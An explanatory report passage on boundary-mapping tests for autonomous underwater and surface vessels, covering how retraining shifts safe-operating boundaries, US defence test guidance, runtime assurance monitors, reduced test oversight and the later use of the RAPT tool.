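The effects of retraining a learned component are harder to predict than those of editing a rule. An engineer who changes the fuel reserve in hand-written software can at least guess which boundaries will move, but retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once, and so move any boundary that depends on the network. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) notes that the same training inputs can produce different models in different training runs, so the boundary can move even when the data stay the same. After retraining, a tester can use the old map to decide where to check first, but can't assume that its safe regions are still safe. RAPT's published missions used hand-written decision software, and Mullins lists testing adaptive and learning systems as future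 work.

A change in the operating area is easier to handle. If the software is unchanged and the map already includes the parameter that changed, such as current, the boundary does not move and only the weights need updating.

### What US defence guidance requires

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational testing, in which the government judges whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It names differential, combinatorial and fuzz testing as examples of suitable methods. Several of its requirements overlap with what a boundary map provides:

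| Requirement | What a boundary map provides | What the tester still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational space and give a rationale for performance across all of it | Predicted outcomes throughout the chosen parameter ranges | Real operating frequencies, and conditions outside those ranges |
| Prioritise test cases where the environment may push the system outside its expected bounds | Scenarios ranked by distance from a boundary | Cases such as data poisoning, which scenario parameters may not cover |
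| Identify the regression tests needed as models are trained | Old boundary scenarios to rerun | A new search of the supposedly safe regions |
| Detect data drift in time | Thresholds to compare with conditions in service | Monitoring of the fielded system |

The manual also requires independent test data that developers never see. A range that gives developers its boundary pairs for diagnosis therefore needs different scenarios for the final test. Any simulation that supports the evaluation must go through formal verification, validation and accreditation, so a map from an unaccredited simulator could help plan tests but should not count as evidence.

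The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A black-box boundary search could still test a vehicle trained by reinforcement learning, but this manual would not govern the vehicle's approval.

The renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no amendments to the manual in a version with entries up to 10 July 2026. The department's *DoWI 3600.03*, an instruction dated 15 July 2026, still directs testers to the parent instruction that the manual implements.

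The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, recommends boundary testing for choosing where to run live tests. It lists RAPT and the JMP add-in by Wisnowski and colleagues among its tools, and warns that the method needs sufficiently representative models and simulations. It presents the main result as a description of where the system operates safely and effectively, which is a more modest claim than a failure rate.

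The same guidebook covers runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches the autonomy software and takes over when the vehicle nears an unsafe state. One difficulty it lists is finding the safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time. A map made beforehand could provide a first version of that boundary if the vehicle can measure the parameters that define it. The vehicle can probably measure a tidal current, but it cannot detect an unmapped obstacle beyond the range of its sonar.

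The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for developmental testers to measure human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. RAPT's underwater missions ran without a human operator, so the resulting maps contain no evidence on either.

These requirements may carry less weight than they did when the department wrote them. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, notes that test policies are binding while guidebooks are generally optional. It also records that the defence secretary ordered staff cuts at the operational test office in May 2025 and a reduction in test oversight that November. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, describes a board created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that can waive testing requirements not set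 by statute. The board could presumably waive parts of the manual.

Officials leading a new Pentagon initiative wrote on 19 October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which autonomous weapons to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competition results have the same weakness as the 57%, because the organisers choose the conditions. Combat results come from real conditions, but they are available only after the vehicle is in use.

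KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would know when a retrained model or a new operating area had made a boundary map out of date.

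### RAPT after Keyport

The RAPT team's last published results, on noisy simulations and sub-boundaries, date from 2019. Uncrewed Systems Technology reported in its August/September 2023 issue that engineers had used RAPT to test whether uncrewed surface vessels comply with the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The report does not name the vessels or give any scenarios, scores or results.

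The laboratory was also working on a separate scoring tool for such vessels, the Performance Analysis Toolset, which Johns Hopkins APL described in a press release the same year. Experts used to grade each manoeuvre by hand from the bridge, and they disagreed, with some wanting a turn of 25 degrees and others 30. The toolset turns their criteria into numerical scores, and several Navy programmes have used it, including those for the Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk vessels.

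Such scores would fill a gap in boundary mapping, because a boundary's position depends on the pass mark. Suppose a vessel's avoiding turn shrinks steadily from 40 degrees at an approach speed of 10 knots to 20 degrees at 20 knots. The boundary lies at 17.5 knots if the pass mark is 25 degrees, and at 15 knots if it is 30 degrees.

To check the toolset, the laboratory planned to run autonomous vessels through the same scenarios as trainee naval officers and have instructors judge the replayed tracks without knowing whether a trainee or the autonomous system had steered. This would give an approving official a human standard, which a boundary map lacks. The toolset's scores correlated somewhat with the instructors' in early results, but the laboratory said it was too soon to draw conclusions and was revising parts of the algorithm.

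The press release does not mention RAPT, so it is unclear whether the laboratory ever combined the two. The most recent dated reference to RAPT is its entry in the September 2025 guidebook, which cites only the team's 2017 article. The public record shows that the Pentagon still recommends the tool, but not which ranges use it, what testers have found with it since Keyport, or whether its results have ever affected an approval.
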